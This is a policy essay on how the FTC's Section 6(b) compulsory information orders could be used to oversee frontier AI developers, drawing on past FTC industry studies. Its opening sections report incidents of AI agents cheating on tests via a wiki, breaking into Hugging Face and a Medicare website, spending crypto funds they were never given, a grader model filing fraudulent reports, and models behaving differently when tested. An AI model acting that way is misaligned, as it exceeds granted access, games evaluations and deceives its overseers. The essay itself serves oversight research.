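# Compulsory information demands as a tool for overseeing AI developers

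## What a compulsory information demand is and why regulators use one

A compulsory information demand is an official order to supply information or documents, backed by a legal penalty for refusal. Tax offices, bank supervisors and competition authorities use them. The best-known such power in the United States belongs to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for competition and consumer protection. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 lets the FTC make a company answer written questions about its business, even if no one suspects it of breaking the law.

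Regulators want such orders because a company nearly always knows more about its products than they do, and the gap is wide in AI. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their own models before and after release for dangerous abilities, harmful outputs and failures of safeguards. They keep the results and largely choose what to publish. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks, or about how well their countermeasures work. Outside assessors don't have much more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, notes that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a developer could train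 and release a catastrophically dangerous model without any government official knowing it existed.

An episode from 2026 shows the gap. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. For about two months, the agents used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board to trade tips on cheating in those tests. They made more than 15,000 edits, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had earlier written to ask OpenAI whether it knew of any cases like its agents'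 July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ryan said OpenAI refused to answer. The European Commission did have an incident report about the wiki, but it would not say when the report had arrived.

The most likely explanation for the difference is legal. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents, but no American law required OpenAI to disclose this one. A company also faces no penalty for not answering a letter from two legislators.

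### The wording of Section 6

Section 6(a) gives the FTC a very broad power to investigate and gather information about the "organization, business, conduct, practices, and management" of companies, partnerships and individuals that engage in commerce or whose business affects it, but no means of compelling answers. Section 6(b) lets the FTC require the same people and businesses to file annual or special reports, or "answers in writing to specific questions", on those subjects and on their relations with other companies and individuals.

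Almost any business can therefore become the recipient of a demand, and the FTC may address a single company or a whole class of them. The exceptions are banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, certain common carriers and, for most purposes, the business of insurance. AI developers fall into none of these categories. The definition of a corporation could matter more. According to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025), it covers bodies organized for their own profit or that of their members, so a charity that tests models for developers may well fall outside it.

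The words "conduct" and "practices", in their ordinary sense, cover how a company tests a model, who approves its release and what has gone wrong with it since. The FTC sets the form of the answer and a reasonable deadline, and it can require an oath. The sworn written answer to a Section 6(b) order is called a special report, and each numbered question or document request in the order is called a specification.

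Written answers are an easily undervalued part of a compulsory information demand. A subpoena obtains testimony or existing documents. The FTC's *A Brief Overview of the Federal Trade Commission* (2002) explains that Section 6(b) also works where "there is no document that contains the desired answers". Suppose a regulator wants to know how many times a developer's safeguards failed seriously in the past year, or which tests the developer planned and then dropped. There may well be no file that contains either answer, so the company has to work it out and swear to it. A recipient that objects can file a petition to quash, which asks the FTC to cancel or narrow the order. A recipient that fails to comply faces a court order and, once the FTC has served a notice of default and a thirty-day grace period has ended, a penalty for each further day.

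### Four routes to the same facts

A regulator can learn about a developer's tests and failures through voluntary disclosure, a one-off order, an investigative demand or a standing reporting duty.

Companies can disclose a great deal voluntarily, but they set the terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. This included raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research to examine what had happened, and they had a few days on site. Nolan reported that their remit covered roughly one week of events and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure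 that continued after that week. David Krueger, who works on responsible AI at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups' access is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that the groups want to stay in the company's good graces.

One-off orders remove that discretion, because the regulator picks the companies, the questions and the date. In September 2025 the FTC sent Section 6(b) orders about children's use of chatbots to seven companies, among them Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). Putting the same questions to competitors lets a regulator compare them, which no company's own publications allow. When the FTC announced an earlier set of orders on AI partnerships, it said the purpose of such studies was to gain a deeper understanding of market trends and business practices. But the answers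 cover only one point in time, and they go out of date as the industry changes.

A regulator can use an investigative demand only when a company might have broken a law. The FTC mainly uses the civil investigative demand (CID), a civil subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency served demands on OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. Investigative demands are suited to examining how one company handled one set of events. But the FTC generally keeps investigations private until it files a complaint, so other regulators and the public may learn nothing for a long time.

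Under a standing reporting duty, legislators define an event and a deadline in advance, and the company must report when the event occurs, without being asked. Drug manufacturers, for example, must file certain agreements with the FTC and the Department of Justice within ten business days of signing them. For AI, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets a limit of 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe, by Nolan's account, and California's SB 53 also contains incident-reporting rules. A standing duty is the only compulsory route that helps a regulator who doesn't know there is anything to ask about, but it misses events that fall outside the legal definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like the wiki episode. Legislators wrote those laws before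 anyone had seen a swarm of agents take over a website. A regulator can draft a one-off order the week after an unexpected event, so the two routes work better together.

### What a developer has on file

When a developer releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, which summarizes the tests it ran and the risks it found. A good card includes bad news about the model. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, listed 44 incidents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards. METR also complains that public accounts often contain too little detail for it to grade the incidents easily. The company holds the fuller record in several kinds of document, and a regulator would have to demand each kind separately.

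Test results come first, including scores on standard benchmarks and on evaluations of specific dangerous skills, such as help with cyberattacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats these as a partial basis for highly consequential release decisions. But if a regulator sees only a reassuring score from after the developer added safeguards, it cannot tell whether the model lacks dangerous skills or the safeguards are blocking them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies must report results from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier results show what the model could do for someone who got round the safeguards or stole the unprotected version, and the later results show whether the safeguards work.

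Red-team reports record what happened when people or automated systems acted as attackers. They are less uniform than benchmark scores because a red team adapts its methods to the system it is testing. The details useful to a regulator are often the ones a summary leaves out: which attack worked, how much effort it took, and whether anyone fixed the weakness before release.

Release decisions also produce documents, at least where companies follow their own rules. Many frontier developers have published safety frameworks that tie levels of risk to required actions. NVIDIA's, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes it, has five levels. At the lower levels, engineering teams document the evaluation results. The fourth requires a detailed risk assessment and a business unit leader's approval, and the fifth requires approval by an independent committee. Anyone drafting a demand can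 use a framework like this as a list of documents that ought to exist, and can learn something if one is missing.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what developers should put in incident reports and what they should keep for investigators who ask, with particular attention to an agent's use of tools and its chain of thought. An incident from a page that OpenAI began publishing after the Hugging Face break-in shows why the records kept for investigators matter. Forlini described it in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A model under test paid for something with funds from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had never given it. The payment alone might look like a mix-up, but the chain of thought showed that the model had doubted whether it had permission and then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

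Staff warnings are probably the hardest records to find. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw warning signs in late May, and that the leaders handling the company's first response in July did not know about them. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company was still rolling out a new process for reporting safety issues internally in mid-September. Before a company has such a process, warnings are likely to be in chat threads and email, where a request for "incident reports" will miss them.

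Developers also publish system cards for the models they release, but some of the worst failures involve other models. The model that drove the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Developers also decide for themselves which cases to publish. In an explanation reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki episode because it considered it similar to examples of misbehavior it had already shared, and because the field had no clear standard for reporting them.

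### Completeness, accuracy and timeliness

Visibility here means how fully, accurately and promptly a regulator knows what a developer knows. These are separate tests, so an accurate answer can still be late or incomplete.

An answer can be accurate and still leave information out. The outside review of the Hugging Face break-in may have been right about everything it covered, but it was incomplete because OpenAI had set its scope.

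An answer is accurate if it matches what the developer's staff believe and what its records show. An accurate answer can still be far from the truth about the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and behave differently. A company can therefore report a test result honestly even though it is a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. The records may also be wrong. Forlini reported that in October 2026 one of the AI models OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation. If nobody had noticed, OpenAI might have copied those findings into a sworn answer in good faith.

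A government can learn of an incident late because the developer was slow to discover it or slow to report it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on September 10, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long". A reporting deadline could have shortened the delay after OpenAI found out, but not the delay before, because OpenAI says it did not know about the access until August.

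### Known failures and undiscovered ones

That earlier delay shows the limit of every demand for information. A demand can reveal only known failures, which are faults, harmful behavior or safety incidents that someone inside the developer has already recorded. If the FTC had ordered OpenAI on July 1 to list every outside system its agents had entered without permission, a truthful answer under oath would have omitted the Medicare breach, because OpenAI had not yet found it.

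Undiscovered failures were not rare in 2026. By mid-October, OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, which the company did not discover or disclose until months later. It added four that week, all from June, and had learned of three of them only in August or September.

Many such failures probably leave traces in logs that nobody has read. None of the agents in METR's catalogue took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if the company had applied it. This is only partly encouraging, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue, and METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies failed to report or catch. A regulator can still ask how hard a developer looked, including what share of test runs its monitors covered, from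 what date, and who read the alerts. The company has or can compile these facts, and they give some idea of how many failures may remain unfound.

A compulsory demand may also give a company a reason to look less closely at its own risks, because it expects to hand over what it finds. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to describe how companies can shape the evidence about their risks. They can control who sees information, influence how far others trust it, or avoid acknowledging a risk at all. They can also influence which research is done, and a demand for existing information does little to address that. One remedy the paper considers is to mandate experiments. Under Section 6(b), the FTC can require a developer to report on the tests it ran and disclose which ones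 it skipped, but it cannot use a reporting order to make the developer run the skipped tests.

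## Early FTC industry studies: meatpacking, electric utilities and cigarettes

The FTC has demanded companies' existing records since its first years, and its early studies show how much such demands can achieve. In its annual report for 1951, the Federal Trade Commission (1952) credited its economic reports with leading, directly or indirectly, to nine important laws. These include the Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921, which regulates meatpacking, and the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which covered electricity and gas. The agency had a reason to overstate its influence, because the same chapter argued for expanding this work.

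### Meatpacking, 1917 to 1919

President Woodrow Wilson ordered the study in a letter of February 7, 1917, two months before the United States entered the First World War. He told the FTC to investigate how companies produced, stored and distributed food and whether they were breaking the antitrust laws, so that "proper remedies, legislative or administrative, may be applied". Congress appropriated $250,000, which became available that July. The FTC studied meat, grain, flour and canned food, but meat was the most important part. Five companies dominated the meat trade: Swift, Armour, Morris, Wilson and Cudahy.

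The Federal Trade Commission (1918) told Congress that it had sent companies schedules, standard forms asking for figures on production, distribution and storage. Accountants and field agents then visited the companies' offices to check their records and compile more data. To learn how the packers competed, agents interviewed people in the trade and read the companies' correspondence. The FTC also held public hearings in seven cities and used Section 6(b) to make Swift report which subsidiaries it owned and controlled.

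The five companies accounted for 82% of the cattle slaughtered for interstate trade in 1916 and controlled 91% of the refrigerated rail cars for beef in 1917. These statistics showed the companies' size, but most of the evidence of collusion came from private papers, whose contents a company would be very unlikely to volunteer on a form. A memorandum book kept by German Sulzberger, a packing executive, recorded a meeting at Armour's office in June 1914, which the FTC took as evidence of an international pool for shipping South American meat. Investigators also found papers about joint funds in the vault of Henry Veeder, a Chicago lawyer who had run the packers' pools in the 1890s. The packers had used this money to pay lobbyists, elect friendly candidates and influence newspapers.

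An FTC examiner named McIsaac had read some of Veeder's papers but had not been allowed to inspect others closely. He swore that he believed Swift had made false entries in its Section 6(b) report on subsidiaries, among other crimes, and obtained a search warrant for about 2,000 items in Veeder's office, including office keys and a file on a church. Veeder challenged the warrant. In *Veeder v. United States* (1918), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit threw it out because McIsaac had sworn to his beliefs without giving the facts behind them, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined review in *United States v. Veeder* (1918). The appeals court did not decide whether Swift's report was false, but McIsaac could make the accusation only because he had seen papers that the company had not written for the FTC.

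In a long public rebuttal, Swift & Company (1919) acknowledged that the FTC had enjoyed "free access" to its files, but complained that investigators published the letters that suited their case, left out others that contradicted it, and sometimes quoted only part of a telegram. Francis Heney, the FTC's special counsel, read extracts aloud at hearings while agents were still searching. The newspaper report *Heney Reads Swift Letters* describes him reading at Omaha from papers taken from Edward Swift's private desk. The packers' lawyers could not cross-examine witnesses.

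The FTC replied that the hearings were a way of finding facts, not a trial. It said it had not called the suspects because a subpoena would have given them immunity from prosecution and questioning them would have revealed the government's evidence. Those are good reasons for not calling them, but they don't justify leaving contrary letters out of a report, if that is what happened.

The FTC and the packers disagreed mainly about what the numbers meant. Each packer's share of the cattle bought at market had barely changed from year to year since 1913, and the FTC concluded that the companies had agreed to divide the supply. Swift accepted that the shares were fairly constant but offered an innocent explanation. It also pointed out that prosecutors had used similar figures in a criminal case that ended in acquittals in 1912. Direct access gave the FTC better facts than the packers would have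 volunteered, but those facts could not settle whether the companies had made such an agreement.

The FTC sent the President a summary on July 3, 1918, 17 months after his letter. It published the full report, nearly 1,900 pages long, in six parts between November 1918 and June 1919.

### What Congress did with the meatpacking report

The Department of Justice acted first, bringing an antitrust case that ended in 1920 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The packers agreed to sell their interests in stockyards, terminal railroads and market publications, and to stay out of retail meat and many other foods. According to Flavin's *The Packers and Stockyards Act, 1921* (1958), the FTC's report also "precipitated action by Congress", which passed the Act after several years of "stormy controversy".

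Flavin was a judicial officer at the Department of Agriculture and had no obvious reason to flatter the FTC, so his view carries some weight. But Congress already had evidence that packers colluded. A Senate committee had reported agreements among them in 1890, and a court had issued a permanent injunction against them in 1903. The FTC added recent, detailed evidence and showed how far the companies had extended their control into stockyards, rail cars and other foods.

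Congress also rejected the FTC's main remedy, which was for the federal government to buy the principal stockyards, all the rail cars used for livestock, the privately owned refrigerator cars, and as many cold stores and warehouses as competition required. Congress chose to regulate private owners instead. In a later summary of its past studies, the FTC credited the Act with adopting its recommendation to separate the packers from the stockyards, but according to Flavin, the packers had already agreed to that separation in the 1920 decree.

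The final Act made the Secretary of Agriculture the industry's supervisor, rather than the FTC, which had just spent two years studying it. Some earlier bills would have put the FTC in charge of the packers, and others would have created a new commission. The Act removed the matters it covered from the FTC's jurisdiction, although the Secretary could still ask the FTC to investigate. It also gave the Secretary the same powers to demand reports and issue subpoenas that the FTC had.

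The results were disappointing. Armour bought Morris in 1923, reducing the five big packers to four, and Time reported that the Secretary of Agriculture had to hear the government's case against the merger. Herrine (2025) writes that the Act has "largely lain dormant" while meat production has changed. A study can give legislators good evidence, but it doesn't determine which agency they choose or whether that agency enforces the law.

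### Electric and gas utilities, 1928 to 1935

By the 1920s, a few holding companies controlled much of the American electricity industry. A holding company owns shares in other companies, and by stacking one on another, investors can control a great deal of property with little money. Suppose each company raises half its capital from voting shares, and half of those shares are enough for control. An investor could then control a $64 million power company with $16 million. If a holding company put up that $16 million, the investor could control the holding company with $4 million, and a second holding company on top would reduce the amount needed to $1 million. Nobody could see this from the power company's books alone, so investigators needed the books of every company in the stack.

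In February 1925, the Senate asked the FTC to investigate control of the electric power industry. The FTC's 1927 report warned that the pyramiding of holding companies had reached a dangerous degree. The report helped prompt a much larger inquiry, which the Senate requested on February 15, 1928. That inquiry covered the finances of electric and gas companies and their holding companies, as well as the utilities' efforts to turn the public against city-owned power.

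FTC economists, lawyers and accountants examined 29 holding companies, 70 intermediate ones and 278 operating companies. They held public hearings and published interim reports every month. One of their main accounting findings concerned write-ups, in which a company recorded its assets at more than it had paid for them. Write-ups could make a company's shares seem to be backed by more valuable assets than they were. They could also help a utility justify higher prices, because regulators often based electricity rates on the value of its assets.

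Some companies resisted the FTC's demands. Electric Bond and Share, one of the largest holding companies, refused to produce some of its records, and the FTC had to go to court. The early FTC often did badly in court. Winerman and Kovacic (2010), in *Outpost Years for a Start-Up Agency*, describe a hostile judiciary in the first half of the 1920s, but they also blame the agency for explaining its decisions poorly and taking on more than its staff could handle.

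The utility study took about seven years. The FTC published the final reports in 1935, and with the testimony and exhibits they came to 95 volumes. It didn't finish the index until 1937. One of the laws the study is supposed to have influenced, the Securities Act of 1933, passed before the final reports came out, so most of the study's influence must have come from the hearings and monthly reports.

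The FTC later described the study as "among the influences" that brought about the Securities Act, the Public Utility Holding Company Act and two further energy laws. This fairly modest claim seems about right. Congress would probably have regulated the holding companies without the FTC, because the stock market had crashed in 1929 and the collapse of Samuel Insull's utility empire in 1932 had hurt a great many investors. But the study gave Congress a detailed account of which practices to stop, drawn from the companies' own books, and this made the case for the law much harder to dismiss.

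In 1935, the year it passed the holding company law, Congress made such studies harder to order. Until then, the Senate or the House could request one by itself, and most of the FTC's investigations had begun that way. Now a request needed a resolution of both chambers and money set aside for that investigation. By 1951 Congress had passed only three such resolutions. The FTC could still start studies on its own, but it had fewer economists to carry them out, 18 in 1951 compared with an average of 33 between 1924 and 1930.

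### Cigarettes since the 1960s

With cigarettes, the law came before regular data collection. In January 1964 the U.S. Surgeon General published a review of the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The FTC then proposed a rule requiring health warnings on cigarette packs. In *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission*, Beales and Muris credit that proposal with leading to the labeling requirements Congress enacted. The pressure for a law therefore came mostly from medical research and a proposed rule, rather than from orders for company records.

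The 1965 labeling law also required the FTC to report to Congress every year on cigarette advertising. For these reports, the agency has repeatedly ordered the largest manufacturers to supply their sales figures and their spending on advertising and promotion. Earlier, after a wartime study of newsprint, it had collected monthly production and sales figures for several years, and since 1947 it had helped publish quarterly financial reports on American manufacturers.

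With a regular series, unlike a single study, the FTC can compare each year with the last, and companies know what records they will need. When Congress's ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio took effect in 1971, the FTC could use the spending figures to see where the money went next. Companies also have less to contest, since they already track sales and spending for their own purposes.

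But the FTC was collecting figures on cigarette sales and advertising spending, which could not show what tobacco companies had learned from their own research on nicotine and disease. Much of that became public decades later, through leaked documents and lawsuits. Regular reports on AI could have the same weakness. A developer might file accurate figures every year on how many tests it ran and how much it spent on safety, but not disclose its worst results because no specification covered them.

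### Whether studies cause legislation

FTC studies were usually less powerful than the famous cases suggest. The FTC's list of past investigations includes many that led to no law, sometimes because there was little to fix. For example, an inquiry into southern livestock prices found no sign of the alleged discrimination, and a second fertilizer study found that American producers were generally competing.

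Even when the FTC found a serious problem, Congress could ignore it for a long time. The Clayton Act of 1914 restricted companies from buying a competitor's shares, but they could get round it by buying the competitor's factories and other assets. For nearly a quarter of a century, the FTC urged Congress to close this gap. Congress did so in 1950, and according to the FTC, supporters of the change relied mainly on its merger figures. The evidence had not persuaded enough legislators to act, but it was very useful once they wanted to.

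Studies can also change what companies do without a new law. After the FTC criticized farm machinery prices in 1938, manufacturers cut them, saving buyers what the agency estimated was $40 million a year, more than 20 times the agency's own annual budget. The country had just been through a recession, so some of those cuts might have happened anyway. The effect of publicity is clearer when a practice depends on secrecy. In 1920 the FTC revealed that a trade association was using a supposed cost study to control the prices of farm implements, and the association promptly dropped the scheme.

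I therefore expect that a study of AI developers would help a law pass if Congress were already considering one, but would have much less effect otherwise.

### What an AI study would have in common with them

Investigators in the meatpacking and utility studies could read company files directly. A Section 6(b) order alone would give the FTC only what a developer wrote or produced in response. The nearest modern equivalents of the files in Veeder's vault are probably internal chat threads and the logs of what AI agents did during tests. An AI study would need a legal right to the kind of access that four developers gave METR.

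An agency overseeing AI would also need staff who could understand what they found. The FTC's staff grew from 193 to 689 in the year to June 1918. By then it employed nearly 200 accountants, mostly to work out the cost of wartime supplies. The AI agency would need engineers who can read test logs and tell when a result is misleading.

Political backing is less certain for an AI study. Wilson's letter on meatpacking came with a promise of remedies, and Congress supplied the money. The Senate requested the utility study and received monthly reports. The FTC can begin an AI study on its own, as it did with its 2025 orders on chatbots, but then no one in Congress has committed to using the answers. Representatives Ryan and Casar showed interest in the subject when they wrote to OpenAI, but their letter provided no budget for a study.

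AI differs most from the older industries in how quickly the facts change. A safety score can lose its meaning when the developer changes the model, the test or the safeguards, whereas a count of cattle or a figure for advertising spending meant much the same throughout a study. An AI study should start with facts that are easier to pin down, such as when a failure happened, who knew about it, and what share of test runs the developer monitored. It would also have to be much faster than the utility inquiry, because a seven-year study finishing in December 2026 would have begun almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Monthly interim reports are well worth copying.

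## FTC studies of drug, data and technology companies since 2001

The FTC's recent studies have been much faster than its seven-year utility inquiry, but most would still be slow for an industry that changes as fast as AI. The table covers seven of these studies and shows the number of months from the orders to the first published findings. The last column lists what happened afterwards, whether or not the study caused it.

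| Subject | Recipients | Orders | First report | Final report | Months to first report | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic drugs | About 100 planned | April 2001 | July 2002 | July 2002 | 15 | Congress wrote the two main recommendations into law in 2003 |
| Data brokers | 9 | December 2012 | May 2014 | May 2014 | 17 | Call for legislation; still no comprehensive federal privacy law in 2024 |
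| Patent assertion entities | 22 firms and their affiliates | September 2014 | October 2016 | October 2016 | 25 | Proposals for changing patent lawsuits |
| Social media and video streaming | 9 | December 2020 | September 2024 | September 2024 | 45 | Call for legislation |
| Pharmacy benefit managers | 6, then 3 more in 2023 | June 2022 | July 2024 | None known | 25 | Separate lawsuit over insulin; settlements in 2026 |
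| AI partnerships | 5 | January 2024 | January 2025 | January 2025 | 12 | No known law or lawsuit |
| Surveillance pricing | 8 | July 2024 | January 2025 | None known | 6 | Request for public comments |

The median wait for first findings was 17 months, and the range was 6 to 45. Two of the waits look shorter because they are counted from late starting dates. The FTC first proposed the generic drug study in autumn 2000, and it says it launched the patent study in September 2013, a year before the law firm McDermott Will & Emery says the research began. Both studies first needed clearance from the White House budget office. Including that time raises the median to 21 months.

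Final reports take longer, with a median wait of 25 months. That median will hold however long the studies of pharmacy benefit managers and surveillance pricing take, because both have already run for more than two years and neither appears to have produced a final report.

If the FTC had sent orders to AI developers in July 2025 and taken the median time to report, it would be publishing its first findings now, in December 2026. It would have written the questions a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

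### Generic drugs

The generic drug study is the best modern example of a Section 6(b) study that led to a law. It concerned the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which Congress passed to bring cheap copies of drugs to market sooner while rewarding companies that invent new ones. Under the Act, a generic manufacturer can apply to sell its copy before the brand-name company's patents expire if it argues that the patents are invalid or that the copy doesn't infringe them. If the brand-name company sues promptly, the Food and Drug Administration normally can't approve the copy for up to 30 months. The first generic company to challenge the patents gets 180 days in which the agency can't approve copies from its rivals.

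Companies could abuse both rules. A brand-name company could list another patent after the first lawsuit, sue again and start a second 30-month wait. It could also pay the first challenger to stay off the market. The 180 days might then never begin, which would keep out every other generic company.

The FTC had already caught some companies making agreements of this kind. In testimony to a Senate committee, Leibowitz (2006), then an FTC commissioner, listed settlements with Geneva Pharmaceuticals in 2000 and Hoechst Marion Roussel in 2001. When the FTC announced the study, it said it wanted to know whether such agreements were "isolated instances" or "more typical". It planned to send orders to 30 brand-name and 70 generic companies and give them 60 days to reply.

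The budget office might have refused to clear the FTC's study. The Tan Sheet's *Generics study* (2001), a trade newsletter report, noted that the office's head, Mitch Daniels, was a former executive of the drug company Eli Lilly. Daniels nevertheless approved the FTC's study.

The answers gave Congress numbers it had lacked. The FTC reported that brand-name companies had sued the first generic applicant over 72% of the drugs in the study, and that generic companies had won 73% of the cases that courts had decided. A lawsuit could delay a cheaper drug for up to two and a half years, even though the brand-name company usually lost when a court ruled. The 73% excludes the 30% of disputes in which courts had not yet ruled, as well as others that companies had settled. Brand-name companies may have had better arguments in those cases.

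The FTC's *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration*, published on July 30, 2002, made two main recommendations: Congress should allow only one 30-month wait per generic application, and companies should have to send certain agreements to the FTC and the Department of Justice. The FTC's chairman presented the findings to the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2003 (Muris, 2003, *Testimony of The Honorable Timothy J. Muris*). Congress included versions of both recommendations in the Medicare Modernization Act in December 2003, about 16 months after the report.

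The FTC's generic drug study provided evidence about which abuses were common, along with remedies specific enough to write into a statute. It can't have started the campaign for a law, because the Senate passed its own bill on generic drugs the day after the FTC published its report.

The requirement to file agreements is the more useful precedent for AI. The FTC used a one-off order to find out which agreements mattered, and Congress then made companies report new ones as they signed them. A study of AI developers could similarly show which safety incidents matter. Current reporting laws leave out events like the wiki episode, and seeing a few hundred incidents that developers have already recorded would help people draft better definitions.

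### Data brokers and patents

The FTC's study of data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information, produced good findings but did not lead to a law. The FTC (2012) ordered nine brokers to explain where they got their information, what they did with it, and whether people could see it, correct it or stop its sale. According to the law firm Hunton, the FTC reported in 2014 that brokers held billions of pieces of data on almost every American consumer and shared data with one another. The FTC asked Congress to consider legislation that would give people more control.

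Ten years later, the public could see more of the brokers' practices, but the main problem remained. Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive privacy law, and some social media companies were buying information about their users from data brokers.

The FTC also used its patent study, *Patent Assertion Entity Activity* (2016), to recommend changes to patent litigation. Patent assertion entities buy patents and make money by demanding payment from companies they accuse of infringement. They often work through many separate legal entities, so an outsider can't easily tell who controls a patent. The FTC obtained data on 22 of these firms, 327 affiliates and more than 2,100 entities that held patents without asserting them. Staff found two quite different business models, which they could hardly have identified from court records alone.

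The FTC's *Collection of Information Methodology*, filed with the budget office to seek clearance for that study, stated that earlier Section 6(b) orders had achieved "100% response rates". That claim looks optimistic in hindsight, because a response rate counts the companies that sent something back and doesn't measure how much they left out. Such omissions became the main difficulty in the studies of pharmacy benefit managers and social media.

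### Pharmacy benefit managers

A pharmacy benefit manager (PBM) runs prescription drug coverage for insurers and employers. It decides which drugs a health plan will cover, negotiates rebates from manufacturers and pays pharmacies. The largest PBMs belong to corporate groups that also own pharmacies. In June 2022 the FTC voted unanimously to study the six largest PBMs, and in 2023 it sent further orders to three affiliated companies that negotiate rebates.

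Two years after the first orders, some recipients still hadn't finished answering. In July 2024, the FTC complained that several "have not been forthcoming and timely in their responses" and warned that it could take them to court. *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2024) accused them of "stonewalling".

Commissioners disagreed about who was to blame. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, suggested that the agency had put its resources elsewhere, including into a rule on non-compete agreements. Khan replied that healthcare economists and researchers worked on the study, while labor economists and administrative lawyers worked on the rule. Ferguson may have been right that more staff would have helped, but that doesn't explain why companies hadn't answered after two years. Even then, the FTC was still only threatening to go to court.

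The FTC published interim findings from its study of pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) in 2024. Fourteen senators from both parties had asked for a progress report that January, and FTC Chair Lina Khan argued that the public should learn of findings as they became available. In the interim report, *Pharmacy Benefit Managers* (2024), staff wrote that the three largest PBMs handled nearly 80% of prescription claims, up from 52% in 2004.

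Because the companies' answers were incomplete, staff concentrated their price analysis on two generic cancer drugs, versions of Gleevec and Zytiga. Pharmacies affiliated with the three largest PBMs often received 20 to 40 times the drugs' average acquisition cost, and much more than unaffiliated pharmacies received. Staff were still asking the companies for the data needed for a full price analysis.

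American Action Forum's *FTC PBM Study* (2024) criticized the FTC's first interim report for its lack of quantitative analysis. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak voted against publishing the report, partly because the work was unfinished. Its data on two drugs were weak evidence about a whole industry, but if the FTC had waited for complete data, the slowest company to respond would have determined when the public learned anything. A second interim report covering more drugs followed in January 2025, after one of the PBMs had sued over the first.

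The PBM study also shows that a reassuring report can remain influential after its evidence is out of date. In 2005 the FTC found, using data from 2002 and 2003, that drugs from PBM-owned mail-order pharmacies were generally cheaper than drugs from other pharmacies. According to Khan, PBMs kept citing that report for years to fight proposed regulation, although the industry had changed drastically. The FTC disavowed some of its earlier work in 2023.

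This could happen much faster with AI. Suppose the FTC reported that five developers had tested their models thoroughly in early 2026. A company could quote that finding in 2027 to defend a model that didn't exist when the FTC asked its questions. With any favorable finding, the FTC ought to list the model versions covered and the date staff stopped collecting evidence.

In September 2024 the FTC sued the three largest PBMs, Caremark, Express Scripts and Optum Rx, over the price of insulin. The agency alleged that they favored insulin with a high list price because they kept part of the rebates. This could leave patients paying more, because many pay a share of the list price. If insulin has a list price of $300 and the manufacturer pays a $200 rebate, the net cost is $100, but a patient who owes a quarter of the list price pays $75 rather than the $25 they would owe on the net cost.

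It is uncertain whether the study led to the lawsuit. The FTC handled the insulin case under a separate file. Judging by the file's number, staff opened it in fiscal year 2022, around the time the study began, so the investigation and the study probably ran at the same time. The interim report discussed how rebates might keep cheaper drugs off the market, so staff on the two projects were at least looking at related problems.

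The PBMs asked for dismissal in September 2025, arguing that they don't set list prices and that their job is to make manufacturers compete through discounts, according to Goodwin's *Caremark Settles PBM FTC Action Regarding Reimbursement Practices* (2026). Express Scripts settled in February 2026 and Caremark in July. By then the FTC had also paused its case against Optum Rx to consider a proposed settlement. The PBMs had sued the agency in return, and that case was also ending, according to Parduhn's *Court dismisses PBMs’ lawsuit against FTC following insulin settlements* (2026).

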